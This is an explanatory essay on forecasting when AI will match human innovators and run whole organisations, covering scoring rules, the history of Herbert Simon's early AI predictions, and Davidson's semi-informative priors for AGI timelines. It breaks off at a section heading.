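# Forecasts of when AI will match human innovators and organisations, and the base rates for judging them

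## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Since the 1950s people have forecast when machines would make discoveries and when they would run organisations. Both abilities appear on a scale that OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024 for tracking its own progress. Its five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Bloomberg reproduced the company's document, and Axios's *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes the definitions: level 4 is "AI that can aid in invention" and level 5 is "AI that can do the work of an organization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* defines level 4 more strongly, as AI that can "come up with new innovations". OpenAI placed its systems of the time on level 1, close to level 2, and treated the scale as a work in progress.

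### The events behind the last two levels

The two wordings of level 4 describe different events. If a model searches the literature for a chemist and she then finds a new compound, the model has helped with an invention, but the idea was hers. The term "innovator milestone" covers any AI contribution to invention or discovery. In its weak form the AI aids human researchers, and in its strong form it replaces them.

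AI that matches a single researcher falls between the two, and can arrive years after the first and years before the second. If a system writes the code and runs the experiments, a person still has to choose the question and notice when a result is too good to be true. Even a system that does all this as well as a scientist replaces no staff if it costs more than the scientist or needs colleagues to catch its mistakes. OpenAI's own plan includes such a gap. The company said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it expects an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described the later system as one that could set its own research questions, though OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher bar with its Superhuman AI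 Researcher, which is AI that does the job of the best human AI researchers, but faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

The "organisation milestone" is AI that does the work of a whole organisation, rather than the separate tasks of its staff. It also has a weak form, a company with one employee and many AI agents, and a strong form, a company with no people. Removing the last employee is much harder than going from ten employees to nine, because the last one handles whatever the agents cannot, from a lawsuit to a supplier who has stopped answering.

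An AI can also make the decisions while people do the physical work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco that works this way. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent in charge hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. By Andon Labs' account, the shop has no human decision-maker. Whether it counts as "a company run by AI" depends on whether the forecaster meant a company where AI makes the decisions or one with no human staff.

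David Manheim, who works on AI policy, objected to the whole scale. He argued that its five items are distinct applications or outcomes, and that OpenAI had no good reason to expect them in that order. Many organisations run grocery stores, taxi fleets or factories without employing anyone who has a doctorate, so an AI might do the work of an organisation without being able to innovate. It might also innovate without being able to work alone for several days. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, points out that Google DeepMind's earlier scale avoids this problem because it grades only performance relative to people, from "emerging" to "superhuman".

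Later events support Manheim on the order. An AI was managing a shop by June 2026, almost two years before the date OpenAI has set for its automated researcher. A defender of the scale could fairly reply that OpenAI had larger organisations in mind, but the definition doesn't specify a size. Forecasters therefore need a separate probability for each event, though these probabilities are somewhat correlated because the same models drive progress on all of them.

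By December 2026, AI had clearly reached the weak innovator milestone. It had gone well past it in mathematics, where an unreleased OpenAI model wrote 722 papers on more than 370 open problems (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). AI had matched and often beaten individual researchers at proving theorems, but it had not taken over their whole job. Nor had it reached the strong form of the milestone, in which AI replaces a research staff. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

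The weak organisation milestone has been reached on a modest scale. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), a column that retells an American story, describes Ben Broca, who founded a software company alone in December 2025 and was on course for $10 million in revenue in 2026 without having hired anyone. It is safest to treat a one-person company worth $1 billion as unconfirmed, since Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, was still asking in March when the first would appear.

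*Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses* (DeVaul, 2026) found that companies described as having no people were usually one person whose agents did the work of ten to fifteen. In June, Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, described firms with no humans as a danger that established companies would face, but his own shops and cafés still needed staff. The strong organisation milestone had therefore not been reached.

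Even a well-defined event can have several dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster, so AI may not take as long. Still, a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

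### Time horizon, uplift and acceleration

The long stretch between AI aiding researchers and replacing them has no obvious event for forecasters to date, so they use quantities instead. Three of these quantities are easy to confuse.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs rather than the time the system runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using over a hundred software tasks. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, meaning that the model should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert that long. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times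 lower than for software, which would turn five hours into three to eight minutes. A forecast that extends the software trend to "all research" or "a whole company" therefore relies on the extra assumption that the trend holds for other kinds of work.

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the people who use it. When AI makes some tasks faster, people change which tasks they do, so the measured uplift depends on which tasks one counts. In a second note, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI doubles her speed at changing the program and leaves her speed at writing documents unchanged.

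- Her old workload now takes six hours where it took eight, an uplift of 33%.
- If she keeps dividing her day equally, she produces four documents and eight program changes. Without AI that would have taken twelve hours, so the uplift measured on her new workload is 50%.
- The gain in the value of her work lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times program changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

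The gap between METR's three figures widens as the speed-up grows. If program changes that used to take five hours each become five times faster, the figures are 67%, 200% and 124%. Someone who reports that AI made a piece of work twenty times faster may be describing work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Acceleration is the factor by which the pace of AI progress exceeds its earlier pace. It is usually smaller than uplift, because AI research also needs computing power, and faster researchers end up waiting for it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute, illustrates the difference with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

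pace of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.83 from the volume of code that Anthropic's staff produce. With computing power held constant, the formula converts this to an acceleration of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are a guess, and a different guess would change the result. A faster pace alone does not prove that AI caused it, because under the same formula, tripling the computing power multiplies the pace by about 1.6 with no help from AI.

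### From a date to a score

A careful forecast of any of these things is a probability distribution over dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company with no people will exist by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2037 and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% for later or never. Her median forecast is 2037, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median forecast is the date at which its combined forecast reaches 50%. Two forecasts with the same median can still differ widely about the next two years. A colleague whose median is also 2037 might give only a 1% chance by the end of 2028, a tenth of hers.

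Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. "Will an AI run a shop by the end of 2026?" is a poor question, because the Andon Labs shop could be counted as either a yes or a no. "Will a shop with no human employee or contractor take $100,000 from customers in one calendar year, according to audited accounts?" is a better one. Sarma and colleagues observe, however, that forecasting platforms have to narrow a broad idea such as AGI to something they can check, and that the narrower target is easier to meet, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys. It also matters who applies the criteria. OpenAI, for example, relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had its research intern.

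Before looking at the details of a case, a forecaster can ask how often similar events have happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. Suppose a company has announced dates for twenty products and met five of them. The base rate for meeting its next date is 25%. But if only eight of those products depended on unsolved research, and the company met its date for one of the eight, the base rate for another product of that kind is 12.5%. The smaller class is more similar to the new case but has fewer examples, and no formula determines which class to use. Forecasters who disagree about AI often disagree about this choice. Whichever class they choose, they should then adjust the base rate using specific evidence about the new product.

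Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster says "80%" on fifty occasions, about forty of the events should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it did not happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The Brier score rewards calibration, and it also rewards assigning higher probabilities to events that happen than to those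 that don't. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

A single score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts fail 30% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's might fail 65% of the time. The overconfident forecaster is therefore only about twice as likely to get any one of these forecasts wrong. But if a forecaster makes twenty separate forecasts at 70% and seven come true, the overconfident forecaster is about 180 times as likely to produce that record. A single failure is stronger evidence when the forecast was nearly certain, because someone who gave 99% and was wrong either had one-in-a-hundred bad luck or was too sure.

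The calculation assumes that the twenty outcomes are independent and that somebody chose the twenty forecasts before knowing the results. Forecasts about AI may not meet either assumption. If models improve faster than expected, many events come early together, and twenty errors may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Forecasts chosen afterwards are a skewed sample, because people remember the striking predictions, whether absurd or prophetic, and forget the dull ones. Forecasts on the largest questions cannot be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record on AGI, because it has not arrived. Forecasters do have records on smaller questions with nearer deadlines, but good calibration on those does not guarantee good calibration on a vague event decades away.

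## Herbert Simon's predictions of 1958 to 1965 and other early forecasts

People who made forecasts about AI in the 1950s and 1960s set deadlines that passed long ago, so anyone can now score them. The best known come from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped to found the field of artificial intelligence, and his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published an address that Simon had given to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

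- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon's theorem prediction is an early forecast of the innovator milestone. He also predicted, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

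### Simon's evidence

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the argument. Operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like production schedules, had mostly dealt with problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions can't be made this way. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to choose words and has no formula for writing a good policy. Simon thought computers could handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options without guaranteeing an answer.

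His main example was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw. It started from axioms and searched selectively among possible steps for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's attack on the field, reports that it proved 38 out of 52 theorems. Simon also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

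A few programs were enough for Simon because he believed they revealed how people think. If people solve every kind of problem by heuristic search, a program that does this in logic already has the essential ability and needs only more rules and more computing to solve other kinds. In another 1958 paper, which Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from the programs they already had.

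The Logic Theorist's results were too weak to support this. Its theorems came from a book that already contained their proofs, so its successes were little evidence that a computer could find an important new theorem. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Since a quite different method did better on the same theorems, proving them was poor evidence that a program thought as people do.

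The predictions met objections at once. Simon and Newell (1958), *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, answered the mathematician Richard Bellman, who by their account considered the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". By 1965, Dreyfus could point out that the chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that no program yet played at amateur level. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a geometry program, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine did so in that time. One admirer of Gelernter's program praised it for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

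Dreyfus quotes a good explanation of the pattern from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. Researchers in that field solved the easy problems first, and because they solved many quickly, they thought a working system was close. The few problems that remained were very hard.

### When the predictions came true

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about 39 and a half years after Simon's address. Crocker (1997) objected in *Re*, an internet forum post, that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds of a real championship. The objection is fair but moves the date by only a few years. Gobet recalls in *Herbert A. Simon (1916* that Simon was pleased but also disappointed that Deep Blue had won mainly by brute force rather than by heuristic search.

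The theorem prediction is harder to date, because "discover" and "important" can be interpreted in different ways. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but devised the strategy themselves. A stronger candidate is the proof of the Robbins conjecture in October 1996 by a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory. The conjecture, from the 1930s, was that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". People had already reduced the problem to a simpler one, but the program found the missing proof by itself. However, the result's importance is debatable, since few other results depend on the conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is clearly important, and mathematicians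 proved it with the help of AI in November 2026.

| Event | Date | Years after the deadline of November 1967 | Years after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | about 9 | about 19 |
| Robbins conjecture | October 1996 | 29 | 39 |
| Chess champion | May 1997 | 29.5 | 39.5 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 59 | 69 |

The proof of the Robbins conjecture best matches Simon's wording, because a machine found it after people had sought one for decades. If that proof counts, his chess and theorem predictions both took about four times as long to come true as he had allowed.

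Simon disagreed. In *OMNI INTERVIEW* (Stewart, 1994), he said that everything but the chess prediction had come true within the ten years. He didn't say which theorem he meant. For music, he said he had played recordings from the Illinois computer to several professional musicians without telling them what it was, and they had found it aesthetically interesting. But in the 1957 address he had already reported that a competent judge found that computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by this standard the prediction had nearly come true before he made it. The published version had required critics to find "considerable aesthetic value". For psychology, he admitted that one could quibble about the word "most". Simon got between none and three of his four predictions right, depending on who applies the criteria.

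On chess, he said he had expected a huge increase in effort, which never came. He now thought it would take forty years in all, which was almost exactly right [citation needed]. Four years later, in Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

### Forecasts of automated organisations

Simon also claimed, in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), that machines would soon be able to take over people's functions in organisations. In his most quoted sentence, he predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates this sentence to 1965, while *This week in The History of AI* credits it to the 1960 book. The New York Public Library's catalogue shows that *The Shape of Automation* (1965) includes both that book and a 1960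 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, which probably explains the confusion. The deadline was therefore either 1980 or 1985.

Simon forecast what machines would be able to do, but he didn't conclude that companies would have no staff. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay on the corporation, in which Simon argued that people would keep the work where their advantage over machines was greatest. A manager who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere. For the same reason, a company might employ people even if machines could do every job. Simon expected people to keep an advantage as flexible problem-solvers who can see, handle things and walk over rough ground. Langlois thought the essay had held up remarkably well, which is true of its account of the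 division of work but not of the forecast about capability. Both deadlines passed more than forty years ago, and AI has yet to reach the strong organisation milestone.

Others made similar forecasts. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". The social scientist Donald Michael, quoted in the New York Review of Books, expected computers and automatic machinery to disrupt the whole labour market, "from executives to menials", in ten to twenty years. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a comment in the journal *Management Science*, answered yes if automation meant systems planning or any mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, a definition so loose that the forecast could hardly fail. Two years before the later of Simon's deadlines, Creative Computing (1983)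 quoted him on colleagues who were still trying to find out how well AI could schedule orders in a machine shop.

### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

Famous forecasts like these are a poor sample of what researchers expected. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

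Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the forecaster's median forecast if there was one, and otherwise the midpoint of any range. For a group of experts, he took the median. If someone forecast only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later edited and reanalysed the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that Armstrong's method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart.

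Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years. The most common forecast was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. This accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant to embarrass the forecaster during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

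Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts forecast no differently from anyone else, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared both as experts and as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In Armstrong's new figures, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The groups did differ, but the numbers of predictions are small, and the difference doesn't show which group is more accurate.

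Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were distributed much like those in the full set. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that forecasts with short deadlines fail sooner, so the failures are a biased sample. For example, thirty people might make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, with ten saying ten years, ten saying twenty and ten saying thirty each time. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, sixty forecasts have failed, and half of those are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. So if failed forecasts look like the full set, the older forecasts were probably different from the newer ones. The fifteen failures also all concern the same event, so they are not independent.

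AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, and added a few predictions, leaving 65. Six of these date from before 1980, and all six put AI less than thirty years away, the median for the whole set. The probability of this by chance is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%, so the early public forecasts were probably unusually optimistic. But when the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough because the questionnaire offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that most researchers did not share Simon's optimism.

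Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests this is partly because people who expect AI soon are more likely to become AI researchers. Bold forecasts are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts still judges AI forecasts to be fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds. The dataset can't yet show how reliable they are, because the median predicted date in it, by Armstrong's coding, is 2030.

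### Applying the record to a forecast made today

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, asked whether people should adjust today's forecasts for the errors in earlier ones. Multiplying the time span of every forecast by four would have corrected Simon's dates for chess and the Robbins conjecture, but it would have made many recent forecasts worse, because their dates were already too late.

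The sceptics also have a poor record. Dreyfus concluded that two of his four types of intelligent activity would require computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only model. Digital computers now hold conversations and prove new theorems, and one beat Dreyfus at chess soon after he had mocked Simon's program. Simon was right that digital computers could do these things, though he got the dates wrong.

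A more useful test is how far a forecast goes beyond its evidence. Simon had seen a machine prove textbook theorems, and he predicted that machines would prove important new ones and then that they would do all human work. Predicting now that AI will keep proving new theorems goes much less far beyond the evidence, because AI has already proved many. Predicting that AI will soon run large companies without people still goes far beyond it, since the evidence so far comes from small businesses that depend on human staff.

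Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is progress through steady work and money, from insight, which is progress that needs a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, and they note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Simon treated the remaining work as grind without showing that it was. Forecasters who extend a trend today make the same assumption, which is reasonable only if the methods behind the trend can also achieve what they forecast.

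The factor of four is a shaky estimate because it comes from two predictions that eventually came true and leaves out any that have not yet come true. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is still unfulfilled after more than three times that long.

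## A base rate from seventy years without success

A forecaster can learn little from Simon's two fulfilled predictions about events that have never happened. The years of failure are evidence about such events, and *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works out how much they should count. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted a starting point for judging when AGI might arrive. He defined AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who goes into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Afterwards she learns only how much effort researchers have put in, and that nobody has built AGI.

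She should start from a prior, a probability set before looking at what current systems can do. Such a prior is useful only for milestones that nobody has reached. In December 2026 that rules out the weak innovator milestone, which has been reached, but not AI that can replace a whole research staff. AGI by Davidson's definition could do that staff's job, so AI that can replace the staff should arrive no later than AGI. A prior for AGI is therefore, if anything, slightly too low for this milestone.

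### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), so after seventy failures it is 1/72, or 1.4%. Dividing successes by trials would give 0/70, which can't be right for something that most experts think possible.

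Laplace's example was the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he believed that the Earth was 5,000 years old and that the sun had therefore risen 1,826,213 times. His rule gave a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise tomorrow. The rule is for people who know only the count, and Laplace explained that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will. Critics called his result absurd, but they ignored this explanation.

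For AI, the rule starts much too high. By this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Simon allowed twenty years for machines to do all human work. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts, falling to 83% if a trial is two years and rising to 99% if it is a month.

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the rule's excessive optimism about the first years to the assumption that all values of p, the chance of success in each trial, are equally likely. Under that assumption, p is as likely to lie between 0.3456 and 0.3457 as between 0 and 0.0001, although many processes rarely succeed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed the rule's dependence on the length of a trial. With no successes in n years, their version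 gives a chance of m/(n + m) for the next m years. After seventy years the correction hardly matters, since their version gives 2.8% for the next two years and Laplace's gives 2.7%. Both versions still give too high a chance of success in the first years.

### Davidson's formula

Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which the forecaster chooses. He kept the one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, and changed the number of virtual failures to match f. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(1/f + n).

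To find the chance of success within the next m trials, one multiplies together the chances that each trial fails. In that product, every numerator except the first cancels with the denominator before it, which leaves (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success within m trials = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2026 there have been seventy failures, so n = 70. For 2027 and 2028, m = 2. Davidson's central choice of f was 1/300, which gives a probability of 2/(300 + 70 + 2 − 1) = 2/371, or 0.54%. With Laplace's f of 1/2, the formula gives 2/73, or 2.7%.

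Both figures are low, but for different reasons. Under Laplace's rule, the figure is low almost entirely because of the seventy failures, which cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With f = 1/300, the failures cut it only to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to be hard is not surprised by seventy years without it. That figure is low almost entirely because of the initial judgement of difficulty. After seventy failures, the formula can give at most a 2/72 (2.8%) chance for the next two years, even if f is 1.

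The number of virtual successes determines how fast the forecaster's estimate changes. If she starts with f = 1/100 and sees fifty failures, her estimate of the yearly chance falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, but only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found both reactions unreasonable. He preferred between half a virtual success and one, and mostly used one, which gives 1/150 in this example. The choice between half and one matters little when f is small. With f = 1/300, the chance for 2027 and 2028 is 0.45% with half a virtual success and 0.54% with one.

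### Where 1/300 came from

Nobody can observe f, the chance that a field succeeds in its first year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the report, thought that a "first trial" was not clear-cut and that the approach was useless. But f is easier to judge when converted to a chance over a longer period. With one virtual success, f = 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299. A forecaster can compare those figures with the history of other technologies, as Davidson did using four reference classes.

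| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten projects, from which he expected less than half a success in ten years | below 1/100 |
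| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly rate at which mathematicians solve them | about 1/170 |

He considered the class of ambitious technologies the most informative, but it is biased because it leaves out the fields that failed. He chose a cautious figure of 1/300 to try to correct for this. He considered the conjectures the least informative, although their data were the best, because he doubted that solving one resembles building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for f was 1/1000 to 1/100.

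Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives his best guess for f as 4%. With f = 1/300, about 4% is the chance, as seen from the end of 2020, that AGI arrives by 2036. An f of 4% would make that chance 15%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research by a hundred people is a weaker test than a year of research by a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also counted trials by research effort, with one trial for each 1% increase in total researcher-years. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much work AGI needs. Counting each researcher-year as a trial would have concentrated almost all of the probability in a period of about twenty years.

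If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole since 1930, this count would give the same answer as calendar years. Davidson put the growth at about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half trials instead of one. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 failures and the 16 years to 2036 as 40 new trials, and the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. This is only about twice the calendar-year figure because faster growth adds past failures as well as new trials. The same method gives about 1.0% for 2027 and 2028 together.

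He also counted trials by computing power, with one trial for each 1% increase in the most computation used to train a single system. To choose f for such a small step, he compared the effects of computing power and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

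Some of his other versions relied on biology. One gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, which he put at 10^24 operations. Another used an estimate of the computation performed over all of evolution, 10^41 operations. Averaging these versions gave a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

The computing figures depended on a forecast of spending. Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Spending passed the cautious case thirteen years early, and some of the trials Davidson expected in the 2030s have already taken place without producing AGI.

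His overall estimate gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the failures up to 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (1% with more cautious inputs, 18% with more aggressive ones) and a 20% chance by 2100. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered the 8% to 4.6%. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2026 to 2036, that is about 0.8% for any two years.

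Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to success being impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative that allows for it. If a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that success is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace, the chance of success in the next year after seventy failures is 1/72², or about 1 in 5,200, instead of 1/72. The difference is so large because Laplace's rule makes an early success likely, so each failure is strong evidence of impossibility. With f = 1/300, the same failures raise an initial 10% probability of impossibility only to 12%. A low initial probability is sensible here anyway, since human brains already do research.

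### How much evidence a confident forecast needs

A prior of 0.54% doesn't show that AI will fail to replace a research staff by the end of 2028. It shows how strong the other evidence must be before anyone should expect it to succeed. The measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the milestone will be reached in time, divided by the probability of seeing it if it won't. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

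odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With f = 1/300, the chance is 2/371, so the odds are 2 to 369, or 1 to 184.5. Reaching a probability of 50%, which is even odds, requires evidence that favours "yes" by about 185 to 1. Under Laplace's rule the odds are 2 to 71, so the ratio needed for 50% is about 36 to 1. Reaching 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, requires a ratio nine times as large in each case.

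| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027–2028 | Evidence needed for 50% | Evidence needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.7% | 36 to 1 | 320 to 1 |
| 1/50 | 1.7% | 60 to 1 | 540 to 1 |
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 85 to 1 | 760 to 1 |
| 1/300 | 0.54% | 185 to 1 | 1,660 to 1 |
| 1/1000 | 0.19% | 535 to 1 | 4,810 to 1 |

Much weaker evidence is needed to reach 50% for a later deadline. With f = 1/300, the odds of success in the ten years to the end of 2036 are 10 to 369, so evidence of 37 to 1 is enough.

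Suppose a laboratory announces that its AI has taken a research project from the first question to the finished paper. If this would certainly have happened by now in a world where AI replaces research staff by 2028, and would have happened in one in five of the worlds where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 5. That raises the probability of replacement by 2028 from 0.54% to 2.6%. However impressive the announcement is, it can't raise the probability further, because the ratio depends on how often such things happen when the milestone is still far away. A single piece of evidence can have a likelihood ratio of 185 only if it occurs in at most one in 185 of the worlds where AI doesn't replace research staff by 2028.

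### Why benchmark trends do not multiply

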